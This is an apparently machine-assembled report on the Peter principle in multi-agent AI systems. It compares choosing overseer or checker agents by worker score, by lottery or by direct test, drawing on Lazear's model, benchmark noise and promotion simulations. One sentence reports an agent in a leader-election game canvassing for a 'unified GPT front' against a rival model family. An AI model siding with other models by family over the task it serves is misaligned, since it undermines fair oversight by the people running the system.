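# The Peter principle in chains of AI agents: choosing overseers by worker performance, at random, or by test

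## The Peter principle and how AI agents come to supervise other agents

The Peter principle holds that people in a hierarchy who do their job well are promoted until they reach a job they do badly. Laurence J. Peter, a Canadian-born educator, and the writer Raymond Hull set it out in their 1969 book *The Peter Principle*. Edge's *The Mechanism of Mediocrity* quotes Peter's wording as "In a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence." Peter and Hull meant the book as satire, but many readers found a serious point in it about how organisations promote people. The Goethe-Institut's *Error in the System* describes Peter's research as more anecdotal than scholarly, and notes that it treats a career as a single line of posts, each one step above the last.

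One of the book's examples is a schoolteacher who teaches children well, so the school makes him assistant principal. He copes in that job too, because the work is mostly with parents and other teachers. Then he becomes principal, which requires good relations with the school board and the superintendent, and he is poor at maintaining them. Nobody promotes him again, so he remains principal.

The Peter principle rests on three claims: the old and new jobs call for different skills, whoever makes the choice looks only at performance in the old job, and people stay in the post where they stop succeeding. Each claim is necessary. If running a school took the same skills as teaching a class, the best teacher would make the best principal. If the board tried its candidates out as principals, it would see their weaknesses before appointing one. And if it readily sent people back to the classroom,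 it would not suffer from its mistake for long.

The same pattern could arise in AI systems, because many now consist of several models, some of which direct or check the others.

### A small chain of agents

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is such a model together with a harness. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for the surrounding software that supplies tools, stored knowledge and other resources. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent differs from a single prompt because it works in a loop. The model issues an action, such as editing a file or running a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action.

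Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel an order within an hour. A manager agent divides the change into parts. One worker adds a "cancelled" state to the order records, another builds the button, and a third writes the refund code. A checker agent reads each worker's code and accepts or rejects it. The manager then combines the accepted parts and returns anything that does not fit.

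*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the roles in this arrangement orchestrator, worker and critic, and describes the arrangement as a de facto standard that teams at different organisations arrived at independently. The critic is always a separate agent there, because language models are biased when they judge their own output. Other papers call the checking agent a judge, verifier, evaluator or monitor, and the managing agent a leader or planner. In this report, "overseer" means any agent that manages or checks the workers.

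The three roles can go wrong in different ways. The worker on refunds has to know how the payment system behaves. The checker has to notice that code that looks fine will refund a customer twice if they press the button twice. The manager can fail even when none of the code is faulty, for instance by not specifying whether the hour runs from the order or from the payment. Two workers then make different assumptions, and each part passes its own check.

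How a team of agents is organised can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same. Lattimer and colleagues report that, on 23 hard research-level mathematics problems, independent agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a team organised in phases solved 78%. These results don't show which model should hold which post.

### What promotion means for a model

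"Promotion" here means that a designer, or a rule the designer has written, assigns a model the role of overseer. The model may also continue as a worker. In *ODSA* (2026), a system for solving hard problems, the same model serves as the manager and all the workers. The manager keeps one running conversation about the problem and never attempts a solution, while each worker is a new call to the model that receives only the problem and one instruction. No one chooses between models for the manager's role in such a system, though the model may still suit one role better than the other.

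In *The LLM Peter Principle*, the blogger subjunct uses the word more loosely, to mean giving a successful model a bigger job. In 2024 the coding tool Cursor had a mode in which the user chose the relevant files and the model edited them. It worked well, so Cursor added a mode in which the model also found the files and ran the commands, and the model made many more mistakes. According to subjunct, such agents later became very good at that job, and vendors moved on to having them direct swarms of other agents. The incompetence was temporary because newer models and better tools arrived, which a person promoted beyond their ability can't expect.

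Removing a bad overseer is also easier in software, if somebody measures its work. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes an artificial company that reviews each agent's performance after every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row is put on an improvement plan, and it is removed if it fails once more. An agent that failed every review would therefore last about twelve projects. The reviews cover task quality, the share of work that passes review, and collaboration. The company uses them to decide which agents to keep, but the paper does not describe how a worker could become an overseer.

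Three quantities make the question precise. The *worker score* is an agent's measured performance at the lower-level task, such as the share of programming problems it solves. *Overseer skill* is how well the same agent would do the checking or managing job. The *transfer correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the two across the candidates for a post:

ρ = Cov(W, S) / (σ_W σ_S)

where W is the worker score, S is overseer skill, and σ_W and σ_S are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that overseer skill rises in a straight line with the worker score, so the best worker is also the best overseer. At 0 the worker score carries no linear information about overseer skill. Below 0, better workers tend to make worse overseers. The *Peter hypothesis* is the assumption that competence in the new post is independent of competence in the old one, which puts ρ at 0.

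An invented example with three candidate models shows why the method of choosing an overseer matters. The figures are percentages, and the two right-hand columns show alternative scenarios.

| Model | Worker score | Checking skill if ρ = −0.69 | Checking skill if ρ = +0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 75 |

*Merit promotion*, which gives the post to the best worker, chooses model A in both worlds and gets a checker who scores 75 in one and 80 in the other. *Random selection*, which draws a candidate by lottery, averages 79 in both. A direct test of checking would find model B, which scores 82. Random selection therefore scores four points higher than merit promotion when the correlation is negative and one point lower when it is positive. Even when the correlation is fairly high, merit promotion does not pick the best checker. The example leaves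 out the *removal cost*, which is what the lower level loses when its good worker moves up. It also treats the scores as exact, whereas a real top score is usually partly due to luck and tends to fall at the next measurement (regression to the mean).

### How an agent gets the overseer's post

Most often a person decides which agent supervises the others. Lattimer and colleagues write that teams arrange their agents from experience and shared rules of thumb, then adjust the design by hand over successive runs. One obvious rule of thumb is to give the top post to the model with the best benchmark results, although nobody seems to have counted how many designers follow it. Designers who do are practising merit promotion, because they use a benchmark of solved problems to measure the worker score and assume that the model will also supervise well.

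A second route to supervision is reputation. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives every agent a worker score between 0 and 1 that moves towards its average performance on past tasks, and uses the score both to assign new tasks and as a sign of trustworthiness.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, a framework whose name stands for dynamic reputation filtering, build the number from the agents' ratings of one another. Each agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. The others mark its solution, and if the combined mark w reaches a threshold for the task, reputation rises:

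new r = old r + 0.1 × w × (1 − old r)

Marks range from 0 to 1, and a mark of 0.8 raises a newcomer's reputation from 0.5 to 0.54. A mark below the threshold lowers it. The framework then gives priority to agents with a high reputation and a low cost for the next task, with a bonus for agents it has rarely tried, so that an unlucky start does not permanently exclude an agent.

DRF's manager, called the core agent, holds its post from the start rather than being chosen by reputation. But DRF does in effect promote good workers, because it gives more weight to an agent's ratings of others when that agent has a higher reputation. The weight is proportional to e raised to the power of the reputation, so a rating from an agent at 0.9 counts about one and a half times as much as one from an agent at 0.5. Lou and colleagues justify this by saying that ratings from agents with a higher reputation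 are typically more valuable, which amounts to assuming a positive transfer correlation.

The experiment cannot test that assumption. All the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-R1, and each was prompted to solve tasks at low, medium or high ability. The published prompt for rating other agents' solutions contains no ability level, so a "low" agent may have rated as well as a "high" one. DRF, choosing three agents from a pool of 18, solved 92.9% of programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, against 88.3% for the next best system. No version of DRF picked its agents or weighted its raters at random.

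Ratings by peers can also be wrong because the rater is incompetent, a problem Peter and Hull saw in offices. Cook (2012), in *evaluate people by input or output*, quotes their claim that a superior who is still competent judges subordinates by the useful work they produce, while one who has reached the level of incompetence judges them by promptness, neatness and courtesy. A checker that cannot tell right code from wrong may reward tidy presentation instead, and the worker score used to decide the next promotion would then be wrong too.

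Agents can also elect their leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentElect, a simulation in which a group of agents harvests a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. Candidates for leader receive personalities that range from altruistic to competitive, and each writes a policy. The other agents vote, and the winner's policy guides the next harvest. Across all runs, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups with no leader and survived more than twice as long. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader.

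In that last comparison, the fixed-leader result is a plain average over four leader personalities. With eight agents running GPT-4o under instructions to be truthful, the average was 167, with results ranging from 101 under a competitive leader to 221 under a "prosocial" one, who aims at the group's reward. Elected leaders averaged 179, which is better than the average appointed leader but clearly worse than the best one. Picking one of the four personalities at random would also be expected to give roughly 167, so the figures suggest that elections may do better than chance. This is only a hint, because Faulkner and colleagues did not test random selection, and their elected groups contained four would-be leaders where the fixed groups had one.

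Votes in AgentElect measure how much a candidate's policy and record appeal to the voters. This was useful information in this game, where vote share and the survival of the resource correlated at about 0.85. But the experiment varied the values in the candidates' prompts and did not vary their skill. Votes can also depend on something unrelated to the job. In one transcript of a leader-election game from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent canvasses for a "unified GPT front" against a coalition led by Qwen, another family of models.

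The phrase "leader election" has a narrower meaning in computer science, so results under that name can mislead. In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) had networks of agents exchange messages and then asked each agent whether it was the leader. A network passed if exactly one agent said yes, and that agent never had to lead the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash networks passed every time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku networks passed 19% of the time.

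Finally, developers can train a model to manage other agents, as *How to Train a Leader* (2025) does with a small model that directs a team. This training targets performance as a manager, which none of the other routes measures directly. However, it usually involves one particular set of workers, and *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) observes that many existing managers need retraining when the pool of workers changes.

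### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have promoted some AI agents from a pool by worker score and others by lottery, then compared how the resulting teams performed. Two papers come closest. *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2025) compares promotion rules and finds that the damage grows with the change in skills between levels, but its "agents" are simulated employees with numerical skills, not language models. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) varies a manager's power to send work back but keeps the models fixed, so it does not compare different models in the manager's role. It also describes the existing evidence on hierarchy in such teams as contradictory.

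*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) tested a controller that randomly told each agent in every round to accept its answer, revise it or explore another. The team's recovery rate was 0.009, compared with 0.061 for a team without a leader and 0.133 for the best leadership rule. Random decisions by a leader are evidently a bad idea, but a leader chosen at random would still make its own decisions, and their quality would depend on the pool of candidates.

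Any answer for AI agents therefore has to combine separate findings on how selection on a past score works in general and how far skill at a task carries over to checking or managing it. Economists worked out the first for human employees long before anyone put one language model in charge of another.

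## Lazear's model: why the best scorer looks worse after promotion

In *The Peter Principle* (2003; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2004), the Stanford economist Edward Lazear argued that people would do worse on average after promotion even if their firm had promoted exactly the right ones. The argument requires only that measured performance is partly lasting and partly temporary.

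Each worker in Lazear's theory has a permanent ability, A, and a temporary component, ε, which is ε1 in the first period and ε2 in the second. The temporary components average zero and are independent of A and of each other. They could be a lucky month or a measurement error. The firm observes only the sum A + ε.

There are two jobs, and a worker's output in them is:

easy job: α + β(A + ε)

hard job: γ + δ(A + ε)

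Here α is larger than γ, and δ is larger than β. Weak workers therefore produce more in the easy job, which has the higher starting amount, and strong workers produce more in the hard job, where ability counts for more. A worker of ability x = (α − γ)/(δ − β) produces the same amount in either job. Everyone starts in the easy job, because Lazear assumes it suits most people better. After one period the firm promotes anyone whose observed performance, A + ε1, is above a cut-off A*.

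### Why performance falls

Consider a group of workers who all have the same permanent ability. The firm promotes those whose ε1 was larger than A* − A. Over the whole group ε1 averages zero, so it must average more than zero once the firm has left out the low values. The same is true at every level of ability, which gives

E(ε1 | A + ε1 > A*) > 0

In the second period these workers get a new passing component that has nothing to do with the old one:

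E(ε2 | A + ε1 > A*) = 0

The promoted workers' permanent ability has not changed, so their performance falls on average by the amount of luck they had in the first period. The workers who were not promoted improve on average, because they had bad luck in that period. These results do not require a normal distribution. Lazear also shows that the cut-off selects workers whose permanent ability is above average.

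In Lazear's extreme case, a firm promotes everyone who gets three heads in three coin tosses. One candidate in eight does. When those promoted toss three more times, only one in eight gets three heads again, and the other seven do worse than before. Their ability hasn't changed, since everyone has the same A and the scores depend only on ε.

This is regression to the mean, which the Victorian scientist Francis Galton worked out from the heights of families. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) notes that scientists still regularly attribute it to a cause that isn't there. In Galton's data, tall parents had children who were shorter than them on average, but tall children also had parents who were shorter than them, and no influence of parents on children can explain both. The same should hold for AI agents. If the best workers are less outstanding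 as checkers, the best checkers will probably be less outstanding as workers, and neither fact shows that the new post harmed them.

*Job Allocation Rules and Sorting Efficiency* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2012) tested the theory on students in Lyon. In the easy job, students had seven minutes to put sets of three letters in the order a sentence described. The hard job used five letters and paid three times as much per answer, with a lower fixed payment. After the first round, a computer added a random number to each student's count of correct answers, and students with a total of 68 or more moved to the hard job. The size of the random numbers differed across three groups. The changes below include the random numbers and put both jobs on the same scale.

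| Range of the random number | Change for promoted students | Change for the others | Students in the right job |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 to 12 | +4% | +12% | 92% |
| −24 to 24 | +1% | +17% | 82% |
| −75 to 75 | −43% | +161% | 43% |

Only the group with the most luck showed a clear fall after promotion, and that result was borderline significant. Part of the improvement in the other groups came from practice, since their counts of correct answers, not counting the random numbers, rose by 8 or 9%.

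Dickinson and Villeval assigned the hard job at random in a further group, and 55% of the students ended up in the right job. Promotion with the most luck placed 43% correctly, but with fewer than 40 students in each group, the gap could easily be chance. Promotion had become in effect random, since the students promoted averaged 60.6 correct answers and those passed over averaged 60.7. Dickinson and Villeval also kept the cut-off at 68 in all three groups, whereas a firm following Lazear's advice would have raised it as luck increased. They defined the "right" job by the student's number of correct answers in the easy one, so the experiment tests the effect of luck but not whether skill at one job carries over to the other.

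### Where the firm should put the cut-off

Because ε2 averages zero, the firm should promote a worker when the best estimate of A is above the break-even point x. If A and ε are normally distributed around zero, the best estimate is the observed performance multiplied by the share of its variance that is permanent:

E(A | A + ε1) = (A + ε1) × σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_ε²)

Setting this equal to x gives the cut-off:

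A* = x × (1 + σ_ε² / σ_A²)

In Lazear's example α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0 and δ = 1, so the easy job produces 1 + 0.5(A + ε) and the hard job produces A + ε. The two jobs produce the same amount when A + ε = 2. If A and ε both have a variance of 1, half of what the firm observes is luck on average, and the formula gives a cut-off of 4. If the standard deviation of ε is only 0.1, it gives 2.02. Lazear prints 4.01 and 2.08 instead, presumably from a numerical approximation.

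In this example, the firm sets the cut-off above the break-even point because few workers suit the hard job, so most of those who score just above that point were lucky. If more than half of the workers suited the hard job, the firm would set the cut-off below the break-even point for the same reason.

The example also shows why Lazear denies that a decline after promotion is evidence of a mistake. With the cut-off at 4, the promoted workers have an average observed performance of 4.42 in the first period and 2.21 in the second. Their output falls from 3.21 in the easy job to 2.21 in the hard one. But if they had stayed in the easy job they would have produced only 2.10, because their first-period luck would not have lasted there either. A firm that promoted everyone above 2 would be making a real mistake, because its promoted workers would produce 1.32 in the hard job when they could have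 produced 1.66 in the easy one. To judge a promotion, one has to compare the worker's output in the new job with what the same worker would now produce in the old one, rather than with output before the promotion.

Lazear adds that firms rarely demote people, which would be strange if most promotions were mistakes. This argument is weaker because, even with the cut-off at 4, about 39% of the promoted workers in the example have a permanent ability below 2, and a firm that could see this would demote them. The theory therefore explains why firms keep most promoted workers in their new jobs, but not why they keep nearly all of them. *Job Assignments under Moral Hazard* (2007) offers a different explanation, in which firms trade off matching people to suitable jobs against giving them incentives to work.

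Incentives could also explain the decline, since people may work hard to win a promotion and then relax. Lazear points out that the losers' output can distinguish the two explanations. If effort is the cause, their output also falls after the contest, but if luck is the cause, it rises. Economists have since looked for regression to the mean in the records of real salespeople. The luck explanation applies to anything with a noisy score, but the incentive explanation depends on workers wanting the higher wage, so it doesn't obviously carry over to language models.

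A firm can also reduce the problem by waiting. In a three-period version of the example, Lazear compares a firm that decides after one period with a firm that waits for a second and then knows A exactly. Total output per worker is 3.000 for the first firm and 3.004 for the second. The gain is tiny because waiting leaves good people in the wrong job for a period, and because only about 2% of workers suit the hard job. Waiting is much less of a drawback with a language model, since a designer can run it on a thousand more problems before giving it any post.

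### When the lost component belongs to the job

So far ε has stood for luck. Lazear also gives it a meaning closer to Peter and Hull's schoolteacher. In this version, ε1 is ability that is useful only in the easy job, ε2 is ability that is useful only in the hard one, and A is general ability, which is useful in both. For AI agents, the worker score is W = A + ε1 and overseer skill is S = A + ε2.

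The proof is the same as before. The firm tends to promote people with a high ε1, who leave it behind when they change jobs, and their ε2 averages zero. Unlike before, workers who stay in the easy job don't improve, because their ε1 is a real skill that they keep. The firm also can't solve the problem by waiting. Ten years of excellent teaching would prove that a teacher is good at teaching, but would provide no information about the part of a principal's job that teaching doesn't involve.

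On a ladder with many jobs, this produces the pattern that Peter and Hull described. At each level the firm promotes the people whose job-specific component is high, so the people who remain have a component below zero on average:

E(ε1 | A + ε1 < A*) < 0

The people who are not promoted are worse at the job than the average person who entered it. Those who are promoted face the same selection at the next level, and each rises until they reach a job where their job-specific component is low. Lazear's "incompetent" therefore means below the average of those who entered the job, which is milder than being unable to do it.

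### What repeating a benchmark can remove

The score of a language model contains both kinds of ε. Some of it is measurement noise, and researchers have measured how much.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in two. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts. Data noise arises because a benchmark contains one set of questions and not another equally good set. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces prediction noise, but only more questions can reduce data noise. Wang notes that repeated attempts are more useful for testing language models than people, because a person who answers a question twice remembers the first attempt. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two models whose scores are near 50% must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically reliable, but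 2 to 4 points are enough if the tester compares them question by question and averages over repeated attempts.

Most leaderboards are less careful, so their winners tend to be lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks into random halves, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by about 2.4 percentage points on average. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks and so less inflation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the two leaders in early 2026 were tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.9 points of that score came from luck. They could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models, so a designer who picks the top model as overseer is already choosing partly at random among those 13. Halving the inflation would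 take about four times as many tasks.

Some of the selection happens before a model reaches a leaderboard. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and released the best. Variants of one model resemble each other, so picking the best of 27 inflates the score less than it would with 27 independent attempts. Yang and Chen calculate that the 27 variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar they are.

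More tasks and more attempts would eventually remove all of this noise. They would not remove the job-specific component, because skill at writing code is still only skill at writing code, however many problems we use to measure it. How well a score predicts performance after promotion then depends on how much of it is general ability.

Benchmark results suggest that much of a model's ability is shared across tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models in which scores on twelve tests had an average pairwise correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. But particular pairs of tests can be only weakly correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of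 hard general knowledge, is only 0.04, though some correlations in that analysis may rest on as few as five models.

These studies correlate one kind of worker score with another, so they don't measure the transfer correlation from working to checking or managing. They also cover pools that mix weak and strong models, whereas a designer usually chooses from a shortlist of good ones, and narrowing the pool lowers the correlation. If the standard deviation of worker scores on the shortlist is a third of that in the full pool, a correlation of 0.73 drops to about 0.34, assuming a linear relationship with even scatter around it.

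### Ten candidates for one post

The firm in Lazear's model can promote as many or as few people as it likes, but a designer who needs one checker has to choose somebody, so raising the promotion standard doesn't help. The calculation below extends Lazear's theory to this case. It is an inference, not an experimental result, and it assumes that W and S are jointly normal and that the candidates are independent draws from the same population.

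Suppose there are ten candidates, and A, ε1 and ε2 each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The worker score and overseer skill then both have a variance of 2, their covariance is 1, and the transfer correlation is 0.5. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the top candidate's expected worker score is 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. On average, half of that is general ability, so the candidate's expected overseer skill is 1.09. Expected overseer skill would be 0 for a candidate chosen by lottery and 2.18 for one chosen by a perfect test of that skill.

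So the best worker is only half as far above average in the new post as the worker score suggested, and anyone who expected 2.18 will think the promotion has failed. Promoting the best worker is still much better than choosing at random.

Measurement noise makes the choice worse. If each worker score also contains noise with a variance of 1, the winner has an expected score of 2.67 and an expected overseer skill of 0.89. Repeating the benchmark until the noise is gone raises the expected overseer skill to 1.09, but only a test of the overseer's job itself could close the remaining gap to 2.18.

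The general formula for the advantage of merit promotion over random selection is

ρ × σ_S × m

where m is the expected highest value among the candidates in standard units, which is 0.56 for two candidates and 1.54 for ten. Comparing a selection method with chance is an old idea in personnel research: Richardson, in *The Interpretation of a Test Validity Coefficient in Terms of Increased Efficiency*, defined the value of a selection test in this way. A perfect test would gain σ_S × m over a lottery, so the transfer correlation is simply the share of that gain that merit promotion achieves. Even a correlation of 0.2 is worth having, since it puts the expected overseer skill in the ten-candidate example at 0.44.

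Both m and σ_S are positive, so the sign of the advantage depends only on the transfer correlation ρ. For the higher post alone, merit promotion does worse than a lottery only if ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.2, the best of ten workers would have an expected overseer skill of −0.44.

The condition assumes that worker score and overseer skill are jointly normal, or at least that expected overseer skill changes linearly with worker score. Suppose three models with worker scores of 70, 80 and 90 have overseer skills of 60, 90 and 74. The correlation is about 0.47, yet the best worker's overseer skill is slightly below the average of 74.7. If overseer skill falls among the top workers, a lottery could therefore be the better choice despite a positive correlation.

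Under Lazear's assumptions, the correlation between W and S cannot be negative, because their covariance is the variance of A. A negative correlation would require that whatever makes an agent a better worker also makes it a worse overseer. Lazear cites an unpublished paper by Faria that proposes a theory of this kind, in which the people who are best at one skill are necessarily worse at another. This could happen with language models if developers tuned some candidates to a worker benchmark in a way that weakened their other abilities.

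Under the Peter hypothesis, the correlation between performance before and after promotion is exactly 0, as in the firm that promotes people for tossing heads. Merit promotion and a lottery then fill the higher post equally well, so any advantage of the lottery would have to come from more often keeping the best worker at the lower level.

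## Simulations of random promotion, and what copying a model changes

The best-known case for promoting people at random comes from a computer simulation that Alessandro Pluchino, Andrea Rapisarda and Cesare Garofalo of the University of Catania published in *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2010). It won them that year's Ig Nobel Prize for management, a parody award for research that sounds absurd at first. The calculation for ten candidates above covered only the higher post, while the simulation also included the effect on the level that the promoted worker leaves.

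The simulated organisation has 160 posts on six levels: 81 at the bottom, then 41, 21, 11 and 5, and one at the top. Each employee has an age and a competence between 1 and 10. New recruits' competence is normally distributed, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. Each step is a year, in which employees over 60 retire and the organisation dismisses anyone whose competence is below 4. It then fills the vacancies from the top down, each with someone from the level below, so one retirement near the top sets off a chain of promotions. Recruits fill the vacancies at the bottom.

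Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo ran the simulation under two assumptions about how promotion affects competence. Under their "common sense" assumption, promoted employees keep their old competence, plus or minus up to one point, so the transfer correlation is about 0.96. Under the Peter hypothesis, the employees' new competence is drawn at random from the recruits' distribution, so the correlation is 0.

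The organisation could promote the most competent employee on the level below, the least competent, or one at random. Its efficiency was the total competence of its members, with higher posts counting for more, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Efficiency began at 69.7% on average. The table gives the change once the simulation had settled, averaged over 50 runs.

| Who gets the promotion | Change under common sense | Change under the Peter hypothesis |
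|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |

These figures appear to be percentage points. Olsson and Proietti (2015) reran the simulation with the original code in *Promoting the best as an incentive*, and they describe the loss of 10 as a fall from about 70 to 60.

Peter's own claim also held in the simulation. When the Peter hypothesis applied, employees ended their careers at the level where they were least competent if the organisation promoted the best, and at the level where they were most competent if it promoted the worst.

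### A hedge and not a best bet

Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo recommend random promotion to an organisation that doesn't know which assumption holds, because it avoids a loss either way. Whether this is good advice depends on how likely the Peter hypothesis is. If its probability is p, the expected changes in efficiency are:

promoting the best: 9(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 19p

promoting the worst: −5(1 − p) + 12p = −5 + 17p

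promoting at random: 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p

All three strategies have the same expected gain, 1.6 points, when the probability p that the Peter hypothesis holds is 7/18, or about 39%. The organisation should promote the best if the hypothesis is less likely than that, and the worst if it is more likely. At a probability of 20%, for example, promoting the best has an expected gain of 5.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random promotion. At 60%, promoting the worst has an expected gain of 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 for random promotion.

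Random promotion is never the best choice on average. In the table, its result is exactly halfway between the other two under both assumptions (2 is halfway between 9 and −5, and 1 is halfway between −10 and 12), so it can't be higher than both.

Random promotion protects against the worst case. Its poorer result is a gain of 1 point, while promoting the best can lose 10 and promoting the worst can lose 5. Promoting the best 47% of the time and the worst otherwise does slightly better, gaining 1.5 points under both assumptions. Olsson and Proietti point out that this mixture gives the highest guaranteed result, but that anyone who thinks the two assumptions equally likely and wants the highest expected result should promote the worst.

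Real organisations probably contain jobs of both kinds. *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations* (Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo, 2011) modelled a mixture. In some posts, a promoted employee's competence was redrawn at random (the Peter hypothesis), and in the rest it carried over from the old job. Switching from promoting the best to promoting at random helped only when more than half of the posts followed the Peter hypothesis. This threshold isn't directly comparable with the 39%, because it is a share of the posts in one organisation, not a probability, and the later model has a different structure.

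### Where the loss comes from

Under the Peter hypothesis, anyone promoted gets a new competence score drawn at random, averaging about 7, so the promotion rules differ only in whom they remove from the level below.

Suppose the three members of a team have competences of 9, 7 and 5, and the organisation promotes one and hires a replacement whose expected competence is 7.

| Who moves up | Expected competence in the higher post | Expected total in the team below |
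|---|---|---|
| The 9 | 7 | 19 |
| The 5 | 7 | 23 |
| One at random | 7 | 21 |

Promoting the best worker therefore takes 2 points more from the level they leave than a lottery does, and 4 points more than promoting the worst. In the pyramid, this loss recurs on five levels. Somebody who draws a 9 in a new post is soon the best on that level, so the organisation promotes them and loses the 9. Somebody who draws a 5 is too competent to dismiss and not good enough to promote, and stays until retirement. At the top, where nobody can leave by promotion, all three rules produce the same average competence.

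*Peter principle*, a blog post whose author rebuilt the simulation, explains the success of promoting the worst in the same way: it replaces a bad score with a new one that is probably better. Pluchino and colleagues found the advantage of random promotion hard to explain analytically and compared it with physical systems in which noise is useful, but the arithmetic above needs no special role for noise. Olsson and Proietti note that the choice only has to be unrelated to competence, so promotion by seniority or friendship can have the same effect as rolling a die.

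Pluchino and colleagues also give an example from outside the simulation of what is lost when promotion takes a good worker out of a job. A hospital that makes its excellent surgeon the director may get a less competent director and a less competent surgeon, which they call a double loss. They suggest rewarding such people with pay or freedom and leaving them in the job they do well.

Their 2011 results also support this explanation. One version of the model let anyone on the level below fill a vacancy, while another allowed only direct subordinates of the person who had left. When the organisation promoted the best candidate under the Peter hypothesis, its efficiency was about 3 points lower with the larger pool. The best person on a whole level is likely to be closer to a perfect 10 than the best of four subordinates, so the organisation loses more by moving that person. With fully random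 promotion, the size of the pool made no difference.

Efficiency rose less when only some promotions were random. In an organisation of 341 people that could choose from the whole level, it rose over 20 years by 5.3 points when all promotions were random, 2.4 points when half were, and 0.4 points when none were.

The loss also depends on how long bad appointments last. A dismissal threshold of 4 removes only about 7% of people given a fresh draw. Olsson and Proietti raised the threshold to 8, which about 70% of fresh draws fail to reach. Every rule then improved on the starting efficiency under both assumptions, although promoting the worst was still the best choice. At 8.5, the tendency for people to end up in jobs they did badly practically disappeared, but few employers could dismiss so many people.

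Olsson and Proietti's main objection is that people work harder when good work leads to promotion. If promoting the best made those promoted 20% more competent, the loss under the Peter hypothesis fell to roughly zero, and at 30% it became a gain. This is a good reason for human organisations to promote on merit, but it doesn't obviously apply to language models, like the incentive explanation above.

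### A copied model can stay in its old job

A surgeon who becomes the hospital's director stops operating. A language model is a file of numerical weights, so a designer can run many copies of it at once, and the best coding model can become the checker and still write code. ODSA, the problem-solving system described earlier, already uses one model as both the manager and every worker.

In the example of the three teammates, if the designer copies a model into the higher post instead of moving it, the team below keeps its total of 21 whichever one is chosen. Under the Peter hypothesis, performance in the higher post still averages 7. The three rules therefore have the same expected result, and random selection loses its advantage. This is an inference from the simulation's rules, and nobody appears to have tested it with real agents.

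The formula for ten candidates can be extended to include the removal cost. Let v be the value of one point of overseer skill and u the value of one point of worker score. Let k be the share of the promoted agent's old work that it stops doing, and suppose an average candidate takes over that work. The expected advantage of merit promotion over random selection is then

m × (v × ρ × σ_S − k × u × σ_W)

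where the other symbols mean the same as before.

For a person, k is 1, so merit promotion is better than a lottery only if the transfer correlation is high enough to make up for removing a strong worker from the lower post. If the two standard deviations are equal and a point of skill is worth twice as much in the higher post, the correlation has to be above 0.5. For a model that the designer can copy freely, k is 0 and, as in the earlier condition, any positive correlation is enough.

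Promoting the strongest model still takes it away from other work when the designer can't afford to use it everywhere. Suppose a project has 30 coding tasks and 10 reviews, each needing one call to a model. Strong model A completes 90% of coding tasks correctly, cheaper model B completes 70%, and the budget covers only ten calls to A. If A does the reviews, B does all the coding and is expected to get 21 tasks right. If B does the reviews, A can do ten of the coding tasks, and the expected number right is 9 + 14 = 23. Using A as the reviewer therefore means two fewer correct tasks from coding, which is worthwhile only if A's reviews save over two more tasks than B's would.

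Under the Peter hypothesis, a designer has no reason to expect A to review better than B. Merit promotion therefore loses two tasks, a lottery between them loses one on average, and keeping A on the coding loses none. Random selection is halfway between the alternatives, as it was in the pyramid. The same applies if a provider limits calls to its best model, or if the designer's hardware can run only one copy of it.

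Copying also makes the result riskier. Each promoted employee in the simulation gets a separate draw of competence, but a hundred copies of one model all have the same skill as overseers. If the best worker is copied to supervise a hundred teams and turns out to be a poor overseer, all of them have a poor overseer. Choosing an overseer at random for each team would have the same expected result under the Peter hypothesis, but some teams would get good overseers and others bad ones. But with copies, a designer who discovers the problem in one team knows about it in all of them.

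### Later simulations favour merit

Random promotion did well in the Catania simulations because a worker's competence in the new post was either almost the same as in the old one or completely unrelated to it. Later researchers changed this assumption or added other features of working life, and their results are mostly more favorable to merit promotion.

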